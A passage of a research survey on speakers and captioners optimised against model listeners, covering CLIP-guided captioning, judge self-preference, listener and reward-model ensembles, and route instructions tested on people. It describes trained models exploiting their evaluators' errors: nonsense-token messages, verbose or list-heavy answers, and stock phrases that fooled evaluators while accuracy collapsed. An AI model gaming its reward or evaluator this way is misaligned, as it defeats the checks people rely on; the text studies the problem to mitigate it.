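| Emitter-suppressor, fluency matched | 73.2% | 63.7% | 4.54 |
| Human | 74.2% | 81.7% | 4.76 |

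ALBEF's figures cover the whole test set, so the difference between the first two columns only approximates the listener gap. CLIP steering raised people's success by 17 points over the ordinary captioner and ALBEF's by 23, so most of the improvement carried over to people. The main result is that CLIP steering beat the older methods, the incremental one by 15 points and emitter-suppressor by nearly 12.

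Much of that advantage depends on how the weights were set. Matching the fluency of the emitter-suppressor captions lowered ALBEF's success by 4 points but raised people's by 10, leaving CLIP steering only 2 points ahead, well within the margin of error. ALBEF had therefore ranked two versions of the same method in the wrong order. It could identify the target from broken English that confused people, so choosing the weight by its score moved the older methods towards such captions. CLIP steering was much less vulnerable to this problem. Its main practical benefit is that a developer can set the weight automatically without ruining the captions. Its advantage over the incremental method was still 12 points after matching.

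Fried and colleagues also tested a version that used CLIP only to rerank finished captions, and ALBEF's success fell from 77.3% to 65.4%. In another version, they kept the word-by-word steering but didn't give CLIP the distractors, and success fell to 57.5%. They didn't test either version on people.

### Training a captioner on CLIP's choices

In the other 2023 study, CLIP's score changes the captioner itself. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, mix each target with 99 random distractors and reward the captioner with

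R = log [ exp(match(c, target)) / Σ exp(match(c, i)) ]

where c is the caption and the sum runs over all 100 images. This is the logarithm of the probability that CLIP picks the target. CLIP stays fixed, and training makes captions with above-average rewards more likely. The main experiments again use ClipCap, in one version that had first learned from COCO, a collection with captions written for the purpose, and another that had learned from Conceptual Captions, whose texts come from web pages.

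The training objective contains neither a captioning loss nor a penalty for diverging from the original model. Lazaridou and colleagues' captioner lost much of its English under similar conditions, with a joint listener, but this one did not. The researchers who trained it noticed no repetition or ungrammatical text, which they credit to the fluent model they started from. Very small training steps (a learning rate of 10⁻⁷) probably helped too.

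The table gives success rates for the version trained on Conceptual Captions. CLIP chose among 100 images in every row but the last. Nocaps (near) and nocaps (out) are parts of one dataset, and nocaps (out) contains only objects absent from COCO.

| Listener and dataset | Original captioner | After fine-tuning | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Conceptual Captions | 82.5% | 94.4% | 81.6% |
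| CLIP, COCO | 73.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| CLIP, Flickr | 76.7% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| CLIP, nocaps (near) | 78.1% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| CLIP, nocaps (out) | 73.6% | 88.7% | 87.7% |
| CLIP, Concadia | 59.2% | 80.5% | 74.0% |
| People, Conceptual Captions, 10 similar images | 36.2% | 47.6% | 42.8% |

People tried to find the images only on Conceptual Captions. For the other datasets, the success rates come from the training listener alone. The captions for those datasets became more similar to human reference captions, which is some indirect evidence that they improved too. On Flickr, CIDEr, a standard similarity score, rose from 27.6 to 36.4, although the reward doesn't measure similarity to human captions.

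People scored 11 points higher with the fine-tuned captions than with the original captioner's, a gain far too large to be due to chance. The 5-point lead over human captions is less certain, at about one and a half standard errors if each figure rests on 500 independent answers. Human captions are also easy to beat on this dataset because many are alt texts, written to accompany images on web pages, and make little sense elsewhere. One reads "digital art selected for the #", and the original captioner had learned to reproduce it word for word. After fine-tuning, the captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars", and people found the picture. Across the test set, the adjectives most typical of the fine-tuned captions were colours such as "red" and "green", while those most typical of the human captions included "new" and "other".

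Captions that people write for a dataset can also be a weak standard. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports that machine captions were more fluent than COCO's human captions and sometimes predicted brain activity better. A model that scores machine captions above human ones is therefore not necessarily wrong, and only a test with people can show whether it is wrong on a given dataset.

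### Fluency, shared encoders and difficult distractors

Fluency explains much of the difference between the methods that Fried and colleagues compared, but it can't explain why people did so badly with the captions of video frames. Those captions were ordinary English sentences from a captioner not optimised for a listener, so a fluency constraint would not have changed them.

A shared encoder is a better candidate explanation. An appendix to *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* allows a rough test by reporting CLIP's success on ImageCoDe with captions from ClipCap, which uses CLIP's image encoder, and from BLIP, which has its own. The figures cover both static pictures and video frames, and both captioners were trained on COCO.

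| Captions | CLIP's success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ClipCap (shares CLIP's image encoder) | 28.7% | 34.0% |
| BLIP (own image encoder) | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Human | 22.3% | – |

ClipCap's captions beat the human ones by 6.4 points, while BLIP's beat them by only 1.7. Much of ClipCap's advantage therefore seems to depend on the encoder it shares with CLIP, although BLIP differs from ClipCap in other ways too. BLIP's captions still did at least as well as human captions whose writers had seen the distractors, so CLIP's difficulty with human captions doesn't depend on a shared encoder.

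Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues also fine-tuned BLIP and found that CLIP's success rate with BLIP's captions rose on the other datasets, for example from 75.1% to 80.8% on Flickr. They conclude that the benefit of their method does not come simply from using CLIP in both the captioner and the listener. That is reasonable for random distractors, but on ImageCoDe, fine-tuning raised the success rate by less than a point for BLIP and more than five for ClipCap. This may be partly because BLIP was fine-tuned for about 1,200 updates, compared with 24,000 for ClipCap.

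The fine-tuned ClipCap had the same CLIP encoder as its listener, yet people understood its captions better than before, so a shared encoder can't be the whole explanation either. The difference may lie in what the captioner had to do to earn the reward. Among 99 random distractors, naming the main objects and colours is usually enough to identify an image, and people can use that information too. The test with people used similar images as distractors but excluded near-duplicates. Ten frames from one scene, by contrast, are mostly near-duplicates. A general caption fits all of them, so people have to guess, while any faint link between the wording and CLIP's image vector can decide the model's choice.

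The static half of ImageCoDe supports this view. OFA also generated its ordinary captions without access to the distractors, yet people identified 48.7% of the static pictures from them and ALBEF identified 54.2%. That gap is 5.5 points, compared with roughly 15 for the video frames. The captioners and listeners differ between the two studies, so distractor difficulty may not explain all of the difference.

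A further experiment in the 2023 appendix replaced 5 or 10 of the random training distractors with images similar to the target. CLIP's success on Conceptual Captions fell slightly, from 83.6% to 82.0% with 10 similar images, and barely changed on COCO and Flickr. Similarity to human captions on COCO fell from 105.4 to 98.7 on the CIDEr scale. The researchers suspect that the harder task, which might have been expected to make captions more precise, led the captioner to overfit the quirks of the fixed listener, but they had no human results to check this.

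Distractor difficulty therefore seems to matter most, with the shared encoder making the problem worse. A caption that scores well by describing something visible mostly helps both model and human listeners, but when the visible differences are too small for the captioner to describe, a high score is more likely to come from something only the model can use. Fluency becomes important once a method searches hard for high scores, as emitter-suppressor did.

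Nobody has yet given people the fine-tuned captions for ImageCoDe's video frames, which would be the most direct test of this. The best fine-tuned version reached 36.2% with CLIP on ImageCoDe as a whole. The appendix presents this as a new state of the art and suggests using the method for video. But unmodified ClipCap captions had already scored higher than human captions with CLIP, even though people could learn almost nothing about the frames from them, so the record doesn't show progress in communicating with people.

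Before using a model as a listener, developers can at least test it on human captions for the same images. On ImageCoDe's video frames, CLIP found only 15.6% of the targets from human captions, while people found more than half in the 2022 study. A listener that fails on most captions people understand is a poor test of whether new captions are clear.

### Do current models still favour machine captions?

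More recent studies mostly compare two captions to see which is better, or use a model to score a caption, so they measure preferences rather than the difference between how well models and people understand captions. In Carmeli and colleagues' flag game, which is closer to the ImageCoDe test, GPT-4o understood its own plain descriptions better than people did.

Many models still prefer their own captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve vision-language models caption 4,500 photographs and then score one another's captions. A model's own captions may deserve high scores, so the researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was overall and compared its scores for each model's captions with those from the other judges. All twelve models rated their own captions more highly than this comparison would predict. For example,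 Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption that mistook wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the other models scored that caption below their own average.

The bias extends to related models. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, one of which reuses the component that connects its image encoder to its language model. This fits the idea that models with shared components prefer similar captions, but the successors also inherited training data, and Koyama and colleagues can't separate the two causes. A weighted combination of five models showed much less self-preference and agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did alone. All the captions came from models, so the study doesn't show whether the judges prefer machine captions to human ones.

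People sometimes prefer the captions that models score higher. In a comparison on 5,000 images, *MONET* (2026) found that people ranked long captions by Gemini and InternVL3-8B above the original captions. Three newer CLIP-type models also gave the long captions higher match scores. *CapArena* (2025) tested automatic measures against human choices between detailed captions and found that every measure overrated some captioners and underrated others. GPT-4o as a judge was less biased than METEOR, a word-overlap measure, but it agreed with people less often than human annotators agreed with one another, particularly when the two captions were close in quality.

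The most recent evidence shows that models can also judge machine captions more harshly than people do. *NOBODY Was There* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026) studied captions that mention people who aren't in the picture, such as "someone is preparing a meal" for a photograph of a kitchen. For scenes without people, 48.8% of captions from 22 open models mentioned a person, compared with 12.5% of human captions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each mentioned one in more than half of their captions.

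The researchers asked people to choose between a human caption and one of similar length by Qwen3-VL-8B. When only the machine caption mentioned a person who wasn't in the image, the odds that people would choose it were about half (0.48 times) the odds when neither caption did. For eight vision-language models doing the same task, the odds were about an eighth (0.13 times), although the models often make this error when they write captions.

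Madinei and colleagues used these judgements for training. Each of the eight models wrote its usual caption for a photograph and another after being told not to mention people, then chose between them. Some choices depended on presentation order. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the rewritten caption 85% of the time when it came second and 57% when it came first, so the researchers kept only pairs where the choice was the same in both orders. They also balanced the lengths, because the captions otherwise grew by up to 44%.

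They then trained 22 models on the selected pairs. Among the 14 models that had taken no part in the judging, the share of captions that mentioned people in scenes without any fell from 46.4% to 10.4%. The researchers also showed 20 people captions that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote before and after training, and all 20 preferred the later ones on average. A judge's bias towards its own writing is unlikely to have affected the training pairs, because the judge had written both captions in each pair.

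## Listener ensembles in a game of coloured shapes

Wang and colleagues studied how a speaker exploits a fixed listener in a world so simple that foreign words are easy to spot. To counter the exploitation, they trained the speaker against an ensemble of separately trained listeners and averaged the listeners' probabilities.

### A speaker with 51,000 tokens to choose from

The games use ShapeWorld, which generates pictures of coloured shapes with captions such as "red square". Each game has a target and two distractors, so guessing wins a third of the time. The listener turns the message and each picture into vectors and computes

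L(t|u) ∝ exp(f(image t) · g(u))

where f is its picture network and g its language network. It learns from ShapeWorld's own captions, reaches at least 92% accuracy on new games, and is then frozen.

The speaker sees all three pictures and writes up to ten tokens. It starts with no English and no captioning model, and learns only from the loss −log L(t|u). The Gumbel-softmax approximation lets training backpropagate through the listener's network to find which tokens would lower that loss. This is a much more powerful search than choosing among 20 sampled captions.

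In one version, the speaker and listener share a vocabulary of 15 tokens, all ShapeWorld words. In the other, they share the 51,000-token vocabulary of the language model GPT-2, but don't use the model itself. The listener is trained on the same captions in both versions, so almost none of the 51,000 tokens appear in its training data.

| Vocabulary | Training listener, familiar games | Training listener, new games | Held-out listener, new games | Share of ShapeWorld tokens |
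|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 36% | 1% |

On new games with the training listener, the speaker with the large vocabulary does slightly better than the speaker limited to 15 tokens, but with a held-out listener it does little better than guessing. Its messages for a red shape consisted of tokens such as "suppressed", "Pagan" and "Mix". The 15-token limit prevents such messages, but the limited speaker also scores lower with a held-out listener, which suggests that it can exploit its training listener a little even with permitted words.

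### Why the listener was so sure

Wang and colleagues blame the poor calibration of their model listener, which was confident about nonsensical text. A well-calibrated listener is right about as often as its probabilities imply, and it should have low confidence on text unlike its training data.

The listener's formula helps explain this. It cannot reject a message, because the three probabilities must add up to 1, and the exponential turns moderate differences between dot products into near certainty. For example, dot products of 6, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. For a token that never appeared in the captions, the listener's internal numbers are probably still close to their random starting values, because training had no examples with which to correct them, but they still produce dot products. With 51,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token messages, and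 a speaker that searches them will find some that happen to favour the target.

To test the diagnosis, the researchers measured the entropy of the listener's answer, which is zero when the listener puts all its probability on one picture and highest when it divides it equally among the three. They used true captions, messages that were about half ShapeWorld tokens, and messages with no ShapeWorld tokens. Entropy should be near zero for the captions and near its maximum for the messages with no ShapeWorld tokens. On those messages, a single listener had very low entropy, while an ensemble of 30 had much higher entropy.

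This test is somewhat easy for the ensemble. The nonsense strings came from a speaker trained against a single listener, so they were selected to make one listener confident. Training a speaker on the ensemble's score is a harder test, because it searches for strings that get a high score from the whole ensemble.

### Averaging the listeners

With n listeners, the probability in the speaker's loss becomes

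L(t|u) = (1/n) Σ L_j(t|u)

where L_j is the probability from listener j. In the invented game with the blue circle, the odd phrase won because the only listener gave it 0.99. Suppose two more listeners, trained separately, join the first.

| Utterance | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue circle" | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| the odd phrase | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

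"Blue circle" now scores much higher than the odd phrase when the three listeners' scores are averaged. All three learned "blue" and "circle" from captions, so they agree on what those words mean. Their training didn't determine what the odd phrase means, so each listener's reading of it depends on its starting values. Each listener may be as overconfident as before, but if they favour different pictures, the average probability for each picture is near a third.

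By a rough calculation, if each listener independently picks the target for one nonsense string in three, 30 listeners all pick it for about one string in 2 × 10¹⁴. More than 10³² ten-token messages would still fool all of them, but the speaker would have great difficulty finding one, and ordinary words are an easier way to lower the loss.

Wang and colleagues trained speakers against 1, 10, 20 and 30 listeners, with ten runs for each size. As the ensemble grew, the difference between success with the training listeners and with held-out ones closed, and the speaker still did well on new games. With 30 listeners, the share of ShapeWorld tokens in its messages rose from 1% to 48.4%, with a spread of 12.3 points. (An appendix gives 51.6% for messages from an ensemble-trained speaker. The two figures add up to exactly 100, so one may be the share of foreign tokens.)

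### Why dropout copies did not help

Training 30 listeners takes a lot of compute, and dropout is a way to imitate them with a single network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, here 10% of them. If dropout stays on after training, the network's output varies slightly from pass to pass, and the average of 30 passes can stand in for the average of 30 listeners. This did not work in the shape game, where the dropout listener was as confident about nonsense as the single listener, and speakers trained against it produced similar messages, such as "Pagan imprison Mix". Dropout rates of 20% and 30% made no difference.

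The likely reason is that the copies share the same trained weights, including any accidental associations with unfamiliar tokens. Switching off a few units rarely reverses such an association. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared the two approaches on image classifiers by counting how often two versions labelled the same picture differently. Dropout versions labelled pictures much as the original network did, while networks with different random starts disagreed far more at similar accuracy.

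A simpler experiment shows the same weakness. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted curves to data with a gap in the middle. Two standard Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap, but Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty stayed about the same everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from several random starts largely restored the expected rise in uncertainty inside the gap.

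Ensembles don't always do better than dropout, though, so calibration has to be measured for each task. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), dropout was better than ensembles at recognising unfamiliar brain signals. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a ten-member ensemble was overconfident while a dropout model was well calibrated, but there were only five test simulations.

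The ensemble and the dropout listener in the shape game differ in training data as well as random initialization. The ensemble members were trained on different portions of the data, so the ensemble as a whole was trained on more games than the dropout listener. This probably matters little for nonsense strings, since none of the portions contained the foreign tokens.

### How far the evidence goes

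No people took part, so the study doesn't measure the mismatch between model and human listeners. The held-out listeners had the same design and the same kind of training data as the training listeners, so they may share mistakes that the speaker can exploit.

A more varied set of models might not solve the problem either. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes strings that look like noise to people but that many language models, including commercial ones, can interpret. The researchers found these by searching for strings that several models could translate back into ordinary language. A speaker that searches for agreement among large language models could in principle produce similar text.

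People would probably have mixed success with these messages. For a gray shape, the ensemble-trained speaker produced "gray gray gray", which is enough if nothing else in the game is gray. For a target captioned "red shape", it produced "rect" four times, which a person might read as a rectangle or as a misspelt "red". The 48.4% figure is only the share of tokens that belong to ShapeWorld, so "red green shape" would score 100% whatever the target.

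Wang and colleagues also compared meanings using GloVe, a set of word vectors in which related words lie close together. When they summed the vectors of all the words in each message, the ensemble-trained speaker's messages were closer to the true captions than those of the speaker with one listener (a distance of 10.4 against 13.0), but repeated words can distort that sum. When they used only the first word, the distances were 8.5 and 8.7, which is no real difference given a spread of about 0.5 for each.

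It is also unclear how much an ensemble adds when the speaker already knows English. The 15-token limit brought success with a held-out listener to 80% without an ensemble. A captioning model or a KL penalty would also have ruled out "Pagan Mix", but the study does not compare the ensemble with either. Its clearest contribution is to identify a cause of the problem, because reducing the listeners' confidence in unfamiliar text improved the speaker without any direct change to the speaker's language.

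*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) had already used ten listeners, and later work on route instructions has tested ensembles on people. Wang and colleagues cite *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019) in support of listener populations, but in its experiments, artificial languages developed with ten listeners were harder to teach to newcomers than those developed with two.

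In a more recent study, *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first taught a speaker from human colour descriptions and then had it play with 1, 5 or 30 listeners. The distance between the speaker's typical colour for each word and the human one was 10 before the games, 40 after games with one listener and 49 after games with 30. Duplicating examples of rare colour words in the initial training reduced the distance after the games to about 27, whatever the number of listeners. More listeners made the range of colours covered by each word more compact, as it is in human languages, but didn't bring the typical colours closer to the human ones. These listeners kept learning during the games and the speaker met them one at a time, so the result doesn't count directly against averaging frozen listeners.

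### When all the listeners make the same mistake

Averaging works in the shape game because the listeners' errors on nonsense are mostly unrelated. Researchers have studied whether this holds for larger models mainly by using reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. A language model trained on those scores can exploit the reward model's errors, much as a speaker exploits its listener's.

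In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used ensembles of five reward models, with a larger model in place of human judgement. They compared the plain average with two more cautious scores, the lowest score from any member and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the cautious scores kept further selection from making the answers worse. The plain average failed to do this when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong.

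In the invented game, averaging the listeners' scores can favour a misleading phrase. If a phrase fools two of the three listeners and scores 0.99, 0.99 and 0.20, its average is 0.73, which beats the accurate but vague "blue" at 0.50. Using the lowest score, 0.20, would rule the phrase out. But if the phrase fools all three listeners and scores 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, it beats even "blue circle" under every one of these rules, because there is no disagreement to penalise.

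Reward models do make such shared mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and turned each into several reward models. An ensemble drawn from all five worked better than one whose members shared their pretraining. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model rated the summaries selected by the more varied ensemble above the original system's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the less varied ensemble and 85% for a single reward model.

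Even the varied ensemble scored some kinds of output too highly. After an assistant was trained on the ensemble's scores, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers that people had preferred in the training data. Summaries doubled in length. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every member of the ensemble had learned to overvalue length.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data because all the members extrapolate in the same way. That seems to conflict with the shape game, where the members disagreed about very unfamiliar strings. The results probably differ because the errors had different causes. The shape listeners had never seen the foreign tokens, so their readings of them were random, whereas the reward models had all learned the same real pattern and extended it too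 far. Listeners built from large pretrained models already know almost every token, so their mistakes are more likely to come from overextending a shared pattern.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if errors were random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

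Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses such overlap as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine count as about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, 30 judges would count as 2.4, and adding more could never raise the total above 2.6. If their errors were uncorrelated, 30 judges would count as 30 votes, which is closer to the situation that makes the shape ensemble work on nonsense.

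Measuring disagreement among judges can't show how large their shared error is. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of an answer that really is that much better. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble or an extra assumption about the judges. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a similar consequence for training. When the members of an ensemble share a bias, adding more of them brings the trained model closer to producing what scores well on the biased average.

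Averaging can still help. When Afrin and Shihab averaged five judges' scores to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, the chosen answer was correct 2.8 percentage points more often than with a single judge, and the judges overrated it less. No more elaborate way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

Longer training gives a model more opportunity to exploit the errors that remain. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on mathematics problems using four different language models as evaluators, one of them the model in training. The reward was the average of the logarithms of their probabilities that an answer was correct. This is stricter than averaging the probabilities, and would lower the odd phrase's score in the invented game from 0.45 to the equivalent of 0.31. Accuracy rose at first, then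 collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted as signs of a correct answer. In a separate run with a single evaluator, giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

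## Route instructions chosen by simulated followers and followed by people

Route instructions can test whether a listener ensemble helps people, which the shape game couldn't do because it had no human players. The speaker describes a given route through a building, and the listener, who knows only the starting point and the description, tries to walk it. The model listener is a simulated follower, a network that reads the instruction and moves step by step through pictures of the building.

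Much of the research uses Room-to-Room, a collection of routes through real buildings shown as linked 360-degree photographs. Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each route, averaging 29 words each. Simulated and human followers move from one photograph to the next and succeed if they stop within three metres of the goal.

### Instructions that help train models but mislead people

By 2021, developers of simulated followers routinely added machine-written instructions to their training data. The usual sources were two speaker models, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, which supplied about 170,000 extra examples. Followers trained on these examples became better at following human instructions, but nobody had checked whether people could follow the machine-written ones.

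In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) had 37 people make 11,886 attempts to follow instructions, with three people trying each one. In buildings that were not in the speakers' training data, people reached the goal 36% of the time with Speaker-Follower's instructions and 42% with EnvDrop's. The next table covers new routes through buildings from the training data. It includes a template system, which fills in stock sentences from the shape of the route and a list of nearby objects, and human instructions that the researchers had corrupted.

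| Instructions | People who reached the goal | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower | 42.3% | 3.64 |
| Template system | 43.6% | 3.48 |
| EnvDrop | 47.7% | 3.83 |
| Human, objects and rooms swapped | 51.3% | 3.33 |
| Human, directions swapped | 58.9% | 3.67 |
| Human, steps dropped, repeated or reordered | 62.6% | 3.85 |
| Human | 75.1% | 4.25 |

The learned speakers did about as well as the templates, even though the templates had correct object labels. People did better with human instructions in which words such as "left" and "right" had been randomly swapped than with either learned speaker. The human instructions were more than twice as long as the learned speakers' (54 words against 22 to 25), but length can't explain much of the difference, because people in a later study succeeded 75% of the time with human instructions that averaged 26 words.

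Instructions can therefore be useful for training a model follower even when people usually get lost following them. A person has only one instruction and needs it to be right, but a model may benefit simply from seeing more routes, with instructions that are right often enough to be informative.

The people who followed the instructions also rated them, saying after each attempt whether the instruction contained mistakes. They rated EnvDrop above the human instructions with swapped directions, although their success rate in reaching the goal was 11 points lower with EnvDrop. Fluent instructions may seem accurate to someone who has gone the wrong way without noticing. Ratings can therefore rank instructions differently than success rates do.

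### How well a simulated follower predicts human success

If people are too expensive to use for every test, a developer might let a simulated follower try the instructions instead. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues trained three such followers on human instructions and compared their scores with people's success. They used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of instructions and asks whether the two measures put them in the same order:

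τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.2 means that the measures order 60% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

For individual instructions, the correlation (τ) between a single follower's success and human success was between 0.15 and 0.19 (a 90% confidence interval). Averaging three followers raised it to between 0.20 and 0.24. These figures somewhat understate how good the followers are, because human success rates based on only three attempts per instruction are noisy, and even a perfect predictor of an instruction's quality would score below 1. Still, a developer who used these followers to choose between two instructions would often choose the worse one.

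The followers were unreliable for ranking whole systems, such as the nine combinations of speaker and building type in the study. The interval ran from −0.22 to 0.44 for one follower and from −0.33 to 0.39 for three, so the data are compatible with no relation. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the followers having learned from Room-to-Room's instructions, which differ in style from templates, corrupted sentences and text from a new group of writers.

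The word-overlap measures BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr showed essentially no useful relation to human success, either for single instructions or for systems. SPICE, which compares the objects and relations mentioned in two texts, ranked systems fairly well by how directly people reached the goal, but it was almost useless for judging single instructions. A simulated follower was therefore better than any of these measures for choosing among candidate descriptions of one route.

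The researchers also built a model listener that scores how well an instruction matches a route instead of following the instruction. It converts both into vectors and compares them, and it was trained on human instructions and corrupted versions of them. On machine-written instructions, it predicted human success about as well as the three followers together, and it predicted people's ratings better. The researchers propose using it as a reward for training speakers. But they measured its accuracy on text that no speaker had optimised against it, and the fixed listener in the captioning experiments became less accurate once it supplied the reward.

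### Separating the candidates from the choice

Choosing instructions with a simulated follower had worked well in simpler settings. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, reranking with model listeners raised human followers' accuracy by 12 to 46 percentage points in a grid of virtual corridors and three small worlds of objects, such as beakers to drain and mix. In one corridor, the ordinary speaker model's instruction was only to walk forward four times. The reranked instruction also mentioned the intersection where the walk should end, which helps a listener who starts facing the wrong way.

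Giving route instructions is harder in photographed buildings, where a speaker can fail either because it never produces a good instruction or because it produces one but fails to select it. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023), in *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models*, devised a test that separates these two failures. They describe any speaker as a bounded pragmatic speaker, which works like a reranker. A base speaker S proposes N candidate instructions for the intended route e*, and a listener model L selects the instruction u with the highest L(e*|u).

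The word "bounded" refers to the small number of candidates. The Rational Speech Acts speaker weighs every possible utterance, which is impossible when the utterances are whole paragraphs.

An ordinary language model fits this description if it selects the instruction to which it assigns the highest probability for the route, S(u|e*), without predicting where a listener would end up. This is an approximation, because such models usually build one likely sentence word by word and don't compare samples. The approximation is reasonable for the speakers in the study, since that sentence was more probable than any of the ten samples in 70% to 90% of cases.

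The test raises either the candidate instructions or the choice among them to human level and leaves the other unchanged. To improve the candidates, the researchers add a human-written instruction and let the speaker choose using its own probabilities. To improve the choice, they keep the speaker's candidates and have a human listener rank them.

They measured the result by how closely people's paths matched the intended one, using normalised dynamic time warping (NDTW). This method matches the points of the two paths in order, allowing one path to linger where the other moves on, and adds up the distances between matched points. In its standard form,

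NDTW = exp(−D / (n × 3 m))

where D is the smallest total distance that any such matching gives, n is the number of points on the intended path, and 3 metres is the success threshold. Multiplied by 100, the score is 100 for a perfect match, about 72 if D averages one metre per point, and 37 if it averages three. Unlike a success rate, it gives credit for getting most of the way and takes some off for reaching the goal by a detour.

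The fine-tuned GPT-2 speaker scored 37.7, the LSTM (an older recurrent network) scored 45.3, and the Transformer scored 49.4. Human-level candidates raised these scores by 6.7, 1.2 and 3.9 points, respectively, while a human chooser raised them by 35.2, 30.9 and 25.8.

The small gains from better candidates prove little on their own, because the speaker still had to choose among the candidates and might not have recognised a good instruction. People did about as well with the best of the speaker's own candidates (72.9 to 76.2) as with instructions written by people (71.0), which is stronger evidence that the eleven candidates usually included a good one.

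Luck may account for part of the human chooser's advantage. The best of eleven candidates is the one that a human listener follows most accurately. If only one person tries each candidate, a bad instruction will sometimes rank highly because that person guessed the right way. Even so, a difference of 26 to 35 points is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that these speakers mainly needed a better way to choose.

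### Choosing with one listener and with ten

Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé then replaced the speaker's own choice with that of simulated followers. In the ensembles, each of ten followers had learned from a different random 90% of the training data and started from different random values. A candidate's score was the average similarity between the paths that the followers took and the intended path:

score(u) = (1/KM) Σ Σ NDTW(path of follower k on attempt j, e*)

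with K followers making M attempts each. A follower that stops one room short still adds something to the score, whereas L(e*|u) only counts exact reproductions of the route. The speaker offered eleven candidates, ten samples and its usual output. People then followed the chosen instructions, with these NDTW scores:

| Who chooses the instruction | GPT-2 | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker itself | 37.7 | 45.3 | 49.4 |
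| One listener (VLN-BERT) | 38.9 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Ten EnvDrop-CLIP listeners | 37.8 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| Ten Recurrent VLN-BERT listeners | 43.4 | 56.4 | 54.2 |
| A person | 72.9 | 76.2 | 75.2 |

Using one simulated listener to choose instructions lowered the results by 5.5 points for the LSTM speaker and 3.2 points for the Transformer. With ten listeners, the same two speakers improved by 4.8 to 11.1 points. GPT-2 gained 5.7 points with one ensemble and nothing with the other.

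The evidence for each of these gains is weak. People tried 75 routes per system, with one person per instruction. Only the LSTM's gain of 11.1 points was significant at the usual 5% level. The gains of 7.8 and 7.9 points with the EnvDrop-CLIP ensemble were significant at the 10% level, and the other three were not significant at either level. The overall result is more convincing because none of the six ensemble results was below the speaker's own choice.

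The single listener in the table also has a different design from the ensemble members, so the table alone can't show that the number of listeners made the difference. An appendix compares one Recurrent VLN-BERT with an ensemble of ten, which is a fairer test. The ensemble was significantly better for both speakers tested.

The headline result, "a significant boost of 11% in success rate", needs some qualification. The published success rates cover only the Recurrent VLN-BERT ensemble:

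| Speaker | Success, own choice | Success, ensemble's choice | Ease of following (1–4), own → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 36.0% | 46.7% | 2.9 → 3.0 |
| LSTM | 49.3% | 54.7% | 3.3 → 3.1 |
| Transformer | 54.7% | 52.0% | 3.4 → 3.2 |
| Human writers | 76.0% | – | 3.6 |

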